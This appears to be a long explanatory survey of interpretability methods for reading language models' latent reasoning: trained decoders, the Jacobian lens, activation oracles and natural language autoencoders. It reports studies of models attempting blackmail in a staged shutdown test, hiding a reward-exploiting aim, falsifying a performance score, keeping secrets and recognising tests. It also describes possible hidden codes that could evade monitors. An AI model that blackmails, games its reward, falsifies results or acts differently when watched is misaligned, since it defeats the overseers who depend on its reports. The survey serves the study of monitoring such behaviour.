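SIM-CoT added 8.2 points to Coconut on GPT-2 and 3.0 points to CODI on the Llama model. On problems like those in its training data, it beat written reasoning only on GPT-2. On three other arithmetic benchmarks, the Llama version averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.6% for written reasoning. DLR scored well below written reasoning in both tests shown, though a 2-billion-parameter version scored higher than written reasoning on MATH-500, with 34.0% against 29.2%.

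The table reports savings in two different measures. CoLT's figure is elapsed time. On one benchmark, the average question took 7.71 seconds with written reasoning and 0.76 seconds with CoLT, mostly because the model no longer had to write roughly 142 tokens of reasoning. The figures for SIM-CoT and DLR are ratios of token counts, which can overstate the gain in speed. When Fan and colleagues timed a 3-billion-parameter SIM-CoT model, it was 1.5 times faster than written reasoning, taking 251 milliseconds per problem instead of 384. None of these figures includes the decoder. Decoding every run for monitoring would reduce the saving, although it could be done after the model had answered.

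Results from different papers are also hard to compare. CODI with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scores 52.7% on GSM8k in Wei and colleagues' results table but 13.3% in the table by Chang and colleagues, who took their figures for older methods from earlier papers. DLR's large lead over older methods may therefore be partly due to weak baselines.

None of the three papers scores the decoded text across a test set. SIM-CoT presents worked examples and measures the distances between latent thoughts. Hu and colleagues show two examples. In one, the decoded text describes where the green slices are in each row of a pattern of circles, then ends with an inference about the missing circle. Chang and colleagues also rely on examples, but theirs include mistakes.

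### What the decoder fills in

One of DLR's test problems concerns Eliza, who earns 10 dollars an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for 5 hours of overtime. The decoded reasoning starts with "Ethan", mentions "extra comic pays", and works out 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60. The model correctly answers 460. In another problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoder writes 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but gives the distances in miles.

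DLR's decoder doesn't see the question, so numbers such as 40 and 60 almost certainly come from the codes. James's solution even uses a different method from the reference solution, which first counts nine sprints. "Ethan" and "miles" probably come from the decoder prior, since the decoder has learned from a million written solutions what they usually contain.

A rough calculation shows that most of the wording in DLR's decoded text has to come from the decoder, even with a very efficient encoding. Each code is one of 10,000, so it conveys at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. DLR uses between six and seven codes per GSM8k problem, and six carry at most 80 bits, enough for ten characters of plain text. Models that write out their reasoning on these problems use about 127 tokens.

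SIM-CoT's vectors have no such tight limit, but its decoder can contribute in another way, by doing some of the calculation. The decoder is a language model of the same design as the reasoner, and once it has written "10 × 3 =", it can do the multiplication itself. A decoded "30" therefore doesn't show that the latent thought contained 30.

The best available measurements come from Fan and colleagues, who used a version of LOTUS trained with an auxiliary decoder and counted how often the top-scoring token matched the written solution.

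| Method of reading | Match |
|---|---|
| Decoder, given the correct earlier tokens | 84.3% |
| Decoder, continuing from its own earlier tokens | 64.5% |
| Decoder's output matrix applied directly to the final latent vectors | 12.4% |
| Standard LOTUS, read through its own output matrix | 70.9% |

The correct earlier tokens add about 20 points, but they aren't available when someone inspects a new problem. The decoder's layers may be translating information that the output matrix can't extract directly, so the 12.4% doesn't show that the decoder invents the rest. To measure the decoder's own contribution, researchers could give it latent thoughts from unrelated problems and see how often its tokens still match.

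Chang and colleagues reply that wrong names and units are trivial and leave the underlying logic intact. In their view, the model has no reason to store such details, so the decoder recovers the structure of the calculation and makes up the rest. That is plausible for Eliza and James, but less so for another example in the paper, in which a lemon tree costs 90 dollars to plant and 3 dollars a year to maintain. It yields 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for 1.50 dollars each. The model correctly answers that it will take 1 year to make money, but the decoded reasoning multiplies the planting cost by the price of a lemon, gets 135 dollars and multiplies that by 12.

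The logic is wrong here too. Chang and colleagues call the numbers reconstruction noise and point out that the final answer is right. But a tree with millions of lemons obviously pays for itself in the first year, so the model could have answered from the question without calculating anything in its codes.

Editing the codes would test their reply. If the model uses the step that decodes to "5 × 12 = 60", replacing it with codes for "6 × 12 = 72" should change the model's answer for Eliza's pay from 460 to 472. An edit that changes only the decoded name should leave the answer at 460. Researchers would need to repeat this on many problems and compare it with random edits of the same size. So far, Chang and colleagues have only cut the codes short, and stopping after four lowered average accuracy by 12.4 points. This shows that the later codes matter, but not that the decoder translates them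 correctly.

### Tied to steps people have written

Training with a decoder makes readable steps more likely, but it requires written steps for the model to imitate. SIM-CoT and LOTUS learned from about 385,000 worked arithmetic problems, and CoLT learned from written reasoning about images. DLR's reinforcement learning lets the model generate new sequences of codes, but it keeps the codebook and decoder fixed and rewards sequences that decode into useful text. These constraints make latent reasoning less appealing as a way to find solutions that people would not have written down.

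The model can still represent more than the solution it was taught. Fan and colleagues looked for numbers from a valid solution other than the one in the dataset. In standard LOTUS, 64.0% of these numbers appeared among the top five tokens at some latent position, and on average they scored far higher than random numbers. In one problem with two ways to reach 108, the latent positions showed 24 and 18, which come from the solution the model had not been taught.

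An auxiliary decoder can hide such alternatives. In the version of LOTUS trained with one, 14.5% of the alternative numbers ranked first at some position when the researchers applied the output matrix directly, but only 5.6% did when the decoder wrote the steps. Training rewards the decoder for writing a single solution, so its output shows one line of reasoning even when the vectors also contain parts of another.

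The same bias could matter more when a model's reasoning includes something missing from its training texts. If a planted hint influenced a latent thought, a decoder trained only on worked solutions would probably still write a calculation.

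## The Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, has no trained decoder, so it avoids the problem of the decoder prior. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) derives the lens from the model's own layers by measuring how changes to an activation affect what the model goes on to say. The paper uses it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read steps that the model completes within a single forward pass and doesn't write down.

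### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation *h*ₗ at one position in layer *l*. The change travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later ones. For small changes, the shift is roughly proportional to the change, so it can be described by a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in *h*ₗ changes.

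The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text like its pretraining data.
2. Compute the Jacobians from each position to the same position and to all later ones.
3. Average them into one matrix per layer, *J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ₗ].
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by *J*ₗ, rescale it, multiply it by the output matrix and sort the words by score.

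Plain vocabulary projection is the special case in which *J*ₗ leaves the activation unchanged. In the toy Dallas model with swapped numbers, projection decoded the middle activation (1.5, 0.5, 1) as "Austin" instead of "Texas". If a later layer always swaps the first two numbers back, *J*ₗ includes that swap and corrects the error. It turns the activation into (0.5, 1.5, 1), which gives "Texas" a score of 4 and "Austin" a score of 2.

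The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes what a direction generally disposes the model to say with how the model uses that direction in that prompt. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, strengthening the "spider" direction would mainly make "8" more likely. In most other texts, which aren't about legs, it would make the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. Averaging over a thousand prompts mostly removes the link to "8" and keeps the link to "spider". The resulting list names concepts the model could put into words if the text called for them, even if it never mentions them in the current text.

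Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with plain projection and the tuned lens on six kinds of prompt. Each required a known intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens found the concept most reliably on all six, but was only modestly better than projection on two. In one example, the model had to work out a planet's colour. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. Projection gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but fragments such as "vah" in earlier ones. The tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final output, already gave "red" 38% of the way through the model.

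The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word. That is acceptable for a tool meant to find intermediate steps, since a decoder that always gives the final answer would not show them.

### The J-space

The J-lens has one vector *v*ᵢ for every token in the vocabulary. There are more of these vectors than numbers in an activation, so without restrictions researchers could write almost any activation as a mixture of them, in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of mixtures that use only a few lens vectors, all with weights of zero or more:

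*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … , with every *a*ᵢ ≥ 0 and at most *k* of them above zero

They usually set *k* to 25 or less. Beyond about 25, another lens vector typically improved the match to a real activation no more than a random vector did. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such mixture, which an algorithm searches for step by step. The rest of the activation is outside the J-space. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

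Several vectors can describe one concept, so 25 vectors don't amount to 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six showed up in the readings at a time across all the relevant layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

### Swapping an unspoken concept

To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. They measured the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activation, *c*(spider) and *c*(ant), and swapped them:

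new *h* = *h* + (*c*(ant) − *c*(spider)) × *v*(spider) + (*c*(spider) − *c*(ant)) × *v*(ant)

If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edit removes 2.5 units of "spider", adds 2.5 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model answered the question about legs with "6" instead of "8". In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also affected the word before the rhyme.

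On 50 questions with one unspoken step, the swap made the matching new answer the model's top choice in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the "spider" vector simply containing some "8", because the two swaps should then work in the same layers.

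The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built a probe for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the part outside did so on 28%. That figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed, which stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space.

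Part of this advantage comes from the way the lens selects directions, which is by their effect on the model's output. But a direction that only promoted the word "ant" would have produced "ant", not "6", so the swaps are good evidence that later layers compute with the concept.

The same edit can change the answers to different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes swapping "France" for "China" and getting China's capital, language, continent and currency. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Swaps worked best for countries, where 42 of 48 succeeded, while none of the 48 for numbers did. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the total to 101. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match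 the lens vectors for number words.

### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words among the model's top ten predictions. They made this exception so that the edit would disrupt the model's reasoning and not just its ability to name the answer.

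With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to almost zero. The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text, picking the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. It did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

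The researchers describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the damaged ones as flexible, but the boundary isn't clear. They say factual recall survives, yet scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, also fell below Haiku's. Multiple-choice questions may survive because the model only has to recognise the answer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

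On GSM8k, suppression did much less harm when the model wrote a chain of thought than when it answered directly. The researchers think the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. This fits the argument that text serves as working memory, and suggests that the lens is most useful when the model doesn't write a chain of thought.

### A word in the list may play no part in the answer

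Two experiments distinguished what the lens can read from what the model uses. In one, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". In the other, it read text with fixed-width lines, and they replaced character counts in the forties with counts in the sixties.

| Task | Is the fact in the readings? | Does the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
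| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Almost never |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | Almost never |
| Report the number of characters in a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |
| Break the next line at the right width | Almost never | Almost never |

After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable throughout, so its presence in the list didn't show that the model was using it for the current task. In the line-width task, by contrast, the model must have tracked the length of the line to break it correctly, but no numbers appeared in the lens's list.

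A word can also appear because the prompt mentioned it. In a test of silent thinking, the model worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, which contained no arithmetic, and the lens gave "nine" and then "seven" in later layers. The answer appeared in the readings almost as often when the prompt included the calculation but didn't tell the model to work it out. The model had still done the calculation silently, but the reading is weak evidence that it did so on purpose.

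A word can also appear in the readings without the model believing that it applies. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the readings. A separate probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely responded, although it responded strongly to real Python. Chalmers's problem with lists of concepts applies here too, because "python" could stand for a fact about the code or for something the model has been asked to suppose.

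### A face, a protein and other things without words

The lens can name what a model recognises in input that isn't made of words. For a picture of a face, its readings included words identifying it as a face. For the raw letters of a protein sequence, they gave the protein's biological function. Plain projection gave mostly noise in both cases. The tuned lens gave sensible predictions of what comes next, blank space for the face and the next letter of the sequence for the protein, but these don't show what the model has recognised.

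The face was drawn with keyboard characters, so it reached the model as text and is not evidence that the lens can read what a model sees in a photograph. The protein was avGFP, a much-studied fluorescent protein. Its sequence and name probably appeared together in the model's training data, so the lens may have revealed a memory rather than an inference from the sequence. Both readings label what the model recognised without reproducing the shape of the face or the structure of the protein.

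Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space is tied to words because the model can produce only words. They predict that models that can generate images could develop a visual part of the J-space.

### Reasoning the model keeps out of its answers

The researchers also looked for thoughts relevant to safety. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens's readings included "leverage" at the emails about the affair, "survival" at the shutdown notice, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

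The researchers then removed 28 lens vectors linked to tests and fiction. The model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. The words "fake" and "fictional" thus corresponded to something that affected the model's behaviour. In most of the edited runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. Removing 28 unrelated vectors instead would help show how much of the rise in blackmail came from the loss of suspicion and how much from general disruption.

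Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readings of this model even when the question was 17 times 23. They never appeared in readings of a comparison model without the hidden aim, and they did not appear with plain projection in the trained model. The test is a good one because the researchers knew what the model was hiding, but it is easier than a real audit because they also knew which words to look for.

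Other cases depend on how a person interprets the list. While Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score, the lens gave "manipulation" and "realistic". Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflected an intention to make the numbers look plausible. Without an intervention to test this, the word could equally reflect what performance scores usually look like.

### What the lens leaves out

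Each lens vector stands for one token, but many concepts need several, so "blackmail" appears only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, including long ones. They had Claude write passages that stop just before a given word, then averaged the model's activations at that point to get a direction for the word. The template lens recovers whole words, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early. The oracle lens, another extension, uses a model trained to write short phrases, so the decoder's own training can again affect the output.

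Even when the lens lists whole words, it leaves out the grammar, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model has connected them. At some positions, the researchers couldn't make sense of the top words.

The useful readings come from layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. These layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the averaged matrix may be inaccurate so far from the output. In the last few layers, the list turns into a prediction of the next word.

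Most of the model's processing lies outside the J-space, and the lens can miss it even within a calculation whose other steps it shows. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the right order. Replacing the vector for "doubled" with the one for "tripled" made Sonnet 4.5 answer 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space, and the lens showed only its result.

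For the same reason, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous model. Misbehaviour that training had made automatic might never appear there.

### Is it a workspace?

The paper's larger claim draws on global workspace theory, in which the brain's many specialised processes run separately and share selected information through a common channel. People can report what is in that channel and reason with it. If the J-space plays this role in a language model, the lens reads from the place where the model combines information for deliberate reasoning. The lens is still useful otherwise, but there is less reason to expect important steps to appear in its output.

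Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, responded at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research and are impressed that concepts found only because the model could report them also turned out to carry its intermediate steps. They aren't entirely disinterested, since the work builds on their own theory, but they also raise several objections.

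Dehaene and Naccache said the first version they saw didn't prove that information enters the J-space all at once, as the theory requires. Gurnee's team then added an experiment in which they blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation followed the blend smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. Measurements that didn't use the lens showed the same change, so the useful range of layers isn't just a product of the method. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a system with limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether its limits resemble those of people.

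They also note that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items people are usually thought to hold in mind, although many of the 25 overlap. The brain's workspace keeps its activity going through loops, while an ordinary transformer passes information forward through its layers. The sequence of layers, and the text the model writes and rereads, may partly make up for the lack of loops.

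People often give sincere but invented explanations of their own choices. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They suspect that the J-space has a similar gap, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient. This is their most important point for decoding because, if they are right, the J-space could contain the model's account of a calculation as well as the steps that produced the result.

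Outside researchers can't repeat the main experiments exactly because the Claude models are closed. Anthropic has released the code and prompts, and people can try the lens on open models through the public website Neuronpedia. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses, includes his replication.

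## Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders write whole sentences, whereas the Jacobian lens lists single words and leaves the reader to work out how they fit together. An oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, while an autoencoder describes the activation without a question. Both are language models, so they can express a negation or a cause, which a list of words can't. However, they can also write a fluent sentence about something that isn't in the activation.

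### Questions with known answers

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering ordinary questions about an activation. They fine-tuned a language model, the decoder, on examples that each consisted of an activation, a question and an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the researchers knew the right answers because they used a "control prompt" to give the target model a known trait or goal, such as talking like a pirate, before recording its activations. A commercial language model wrote the control prompts, questions and answers. The decoder received the activation but not the control prompt, so it learned to answer from the activation.

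In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) expanded the training data to about a million examples. They kept the LatentQA questions and added yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. That task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. After one of the oracle's first layers, the researchers add the activation *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at the placeholder:

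*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it to *h*. The oracle therefore gets the activation's direction but not its length.

The oracle learned only from activations of the original model, but the main tests used versions fine-tuned to conceal information. In one test, 20 versions of the open model Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside a model. In another, a Llama model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than a method that only prompts the model to complete a line such as "The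 secret is".

An oracle can answer correctly without decoding anything the model worked out, by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only "My name is" and a name. The person's favourite food isn't in that text, so an oracle that names it must have got it elsewhere. On the open models, training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14%, while the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The facts may not have been firmly encoded, since the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about them but did little better than chance on yes/no versions.

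Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracle to express uncertainty, and it often guesses. Its guesses may also draw on its own knowledge, a concern that *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines.

### An oracle for latent thoughts

iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an attempt to train such an oracle on the latent thoughts of a Llama version of CODI. The oracle's training tasks were to predict how removing a step would affect the answer, to predict the answer early, and to reconstruct the question from the latent thoughts and the answer. The resulting readings were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, for example, the oracle gave "72", which was the final answer.

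The author thinks the oracle learned to find the final answer and little else because every training task involved that answer. Vocabulary projection on the same model did better, giving higher scores to the numbers and operations in the correct solution than to others. So at least some of the steps could be decoded, but the oracle didn't report them. Better training questions are hard to write because knowing the right answers about a latent thought requires already being able to decode it.

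The notes also argue that latent thoughts could be safer than written ones if good decoders existed. Unlike a chain of thought, a latent thought has no separate readable version for the model to adjust, and the model probably has less control over how an oracle will read it. The author adds that a model that learns to scheme in writing might become more dishonest in general, and that latent reasoning leaves fewer items to inspect. The author still leans towards thinking that latent reasoning is worse for safety.

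The argument about faking is plausible but incomplete. Even if the model can't fake a latent thought, the oracle can still produce a made-up account of it, as this one did. Models can also shift their activations when told to imagine something, as the Jacobian lens experiments showed. And if developers trained a model to get harmless verdicts from an oracle, they would recreate the pressure to look good that makes graded chains of thought unreliable.

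The author also suggests using reinforcement learning to find ordinary text that leaves the model in the same hidden state as a latent thought. Natural language autoencoders apply a related idea to ordinary activations, which removes the need for known answers.

### A round trip through text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built the method at Anthropic from two modified copies of the target model (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of the activation in four or five short passages. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

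Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one:

loss = E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *z* is the explanation and *R* is the reconstructor. The researchers scale all activations to length 1. If the original is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. To make losses easier to compare, they report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

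FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

FVE is 0.8 when the loss is 0.08 and the average squared distance is 0.4. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the mean activation gives 0.

At each training step, the verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, and both networks then learn from them in different ways:

- The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Training adjusts its weights so that its output for each explanation moves closer to the real activation.
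- The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because the error can't pass back through a choice of words. Its reward is the negative squared distance. For the open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and those that score better than the others become more likely.

The loss does not require the verbalizer to write readable English, and an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They show Claude Opus 4.5 a text that stops partway and ask it which four or five features a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the summaries.

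The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty during reinforcement learning discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its initial style. In some early runs without a warm start, FVE rose while the text became gibberish. The training setup makes the explanations readable, and they begin as another model's guesses about what the target model is thinking.

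The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Describing a single activation also takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated Lindsey and colleagues' rhyming test on Claude Opus 4.6, with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, and the model went on to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then used the reconstructor to test whether the activation held a plan that affected the rhyme:

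1. Edit the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Run the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and subtract the first vector from the second to get a difference, Δ.
3. Add this difference to the model's real activation at the line break: new *h* = *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength.
4. Let the model write the second line.

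Adding only the difference keeps everything in the real activation that the explanation missed. When the difference was added strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt one didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did so consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

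The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and applied the resulting difference vector, odd answers became more common than with a random vector. The behaviour is fragile, though, and doesn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

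Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker interpretation, that the added vector acts much like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. If so, the activation influences the choice but could represent a belief, an instruction or a tendency towards one kind of output.

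### Suspicions the model doesn't state

Anthropic's most prominent use of the method is to look for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass safety checks and then behave differently in real use. In one transcript from a blackmail test like the one in the Jacobian lens study, Opus 4.6's written reasoning showed no suspicion, but an explanation of its activations contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

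To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had another model check for references to a test. They counted a whole transcript as aware if they found one such reference. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never stated a suspicion that it was being tested.

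The percentages are hard to interpret because a single reference to a test is enough for a transcript to count as aware. If 1% of explanations mistakenly referred to a test, and the mistakes were independent, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of transcripts with 50 explanations would count as aware. The low rate on real conversations suggests that mistakes are much rarer there, but they could be more common on prompts that look like exam questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing conditions.

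They also changed conditions that should raise or lower the model's measured awareness of being tested. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised it on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic, such as turning a chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory, lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within noise.

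Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. Formatting alone can't explain the steering results, because the prompts stayed the same, but the added vector may represent artificiality in general. The results support the claim that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use and that the explanations track it, but they don't establish that the model believes it is in a test.

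The method also misses cases where the model suspects it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model stated this suspicion more often than it appeared in the explanations. It was missing even from explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion, so an explanation that doesn't mention testing is poor evidence that the model suspects nothing.

### Using explanations in an audit

The method's most convincing results come from cases where an explanation suggested a cause and researchers then found it by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The explanations mentioned Russian before anything in the conversation hinted at it, and changing "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the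 answer in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and relied on that result. A separate analysis of the model's features confirmed that the early calculation outweighed the tool's output.

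Someone would have had to ask an oracle about Russian, and the question itself might have prompted a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by up to 10%. One oracle, when asked why a model had responded as it did to a request involving electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Training on the autoencoder task first produced better oracles than question-answer training alone, but so did training first on a task that needs less compute, in which the model reconstructs the preceding text.

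For a more systematic test, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a hidden aim. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to exploit 47 of them while concealing why. An automated auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find both the odd behaviour and the reason for it. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one.

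The autoencoder had two advantages in this test. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had found features for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford study. Some explanations named the study even when the prompt was unrelated. That helps an auditor looking for a secret, but the name may have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation.

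The benefit also depended on what else the auditor could use. When it could search only the pretraining texts, it often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no advantage. The autoencoder mainly helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours the auditor found.

Anthropic has also used the method on later models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the method revealed apparent reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompts nor the model's output mentioned grading.

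### Looking for a hidden code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. An explanation might read as ordinary English while the order of its passages or an unusual choice of words conveyed something else to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the form of explanations while keeping their meaning, which should make FVE fall sharply if the text contained such a code.

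Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its passages and translating it into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Reducing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but that also removes ordinary information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) independently checked one released autoencoder by having an uninvolved model rewrite its explanations. The rewriting moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as swapping in another activation's explanation did.

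These tests make it unlikely that the verbalizer uses a code based on wording or order. But a paraphrase keeps the content, including any false content. If the verbalizer learned to mention a certain king whenever a text had a formal tone, the king's name would survive paraphrasing and translation into French. The reconstructor could use the name as a signal for formality, while a reader would take it as a statement about the text.

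### Invented details

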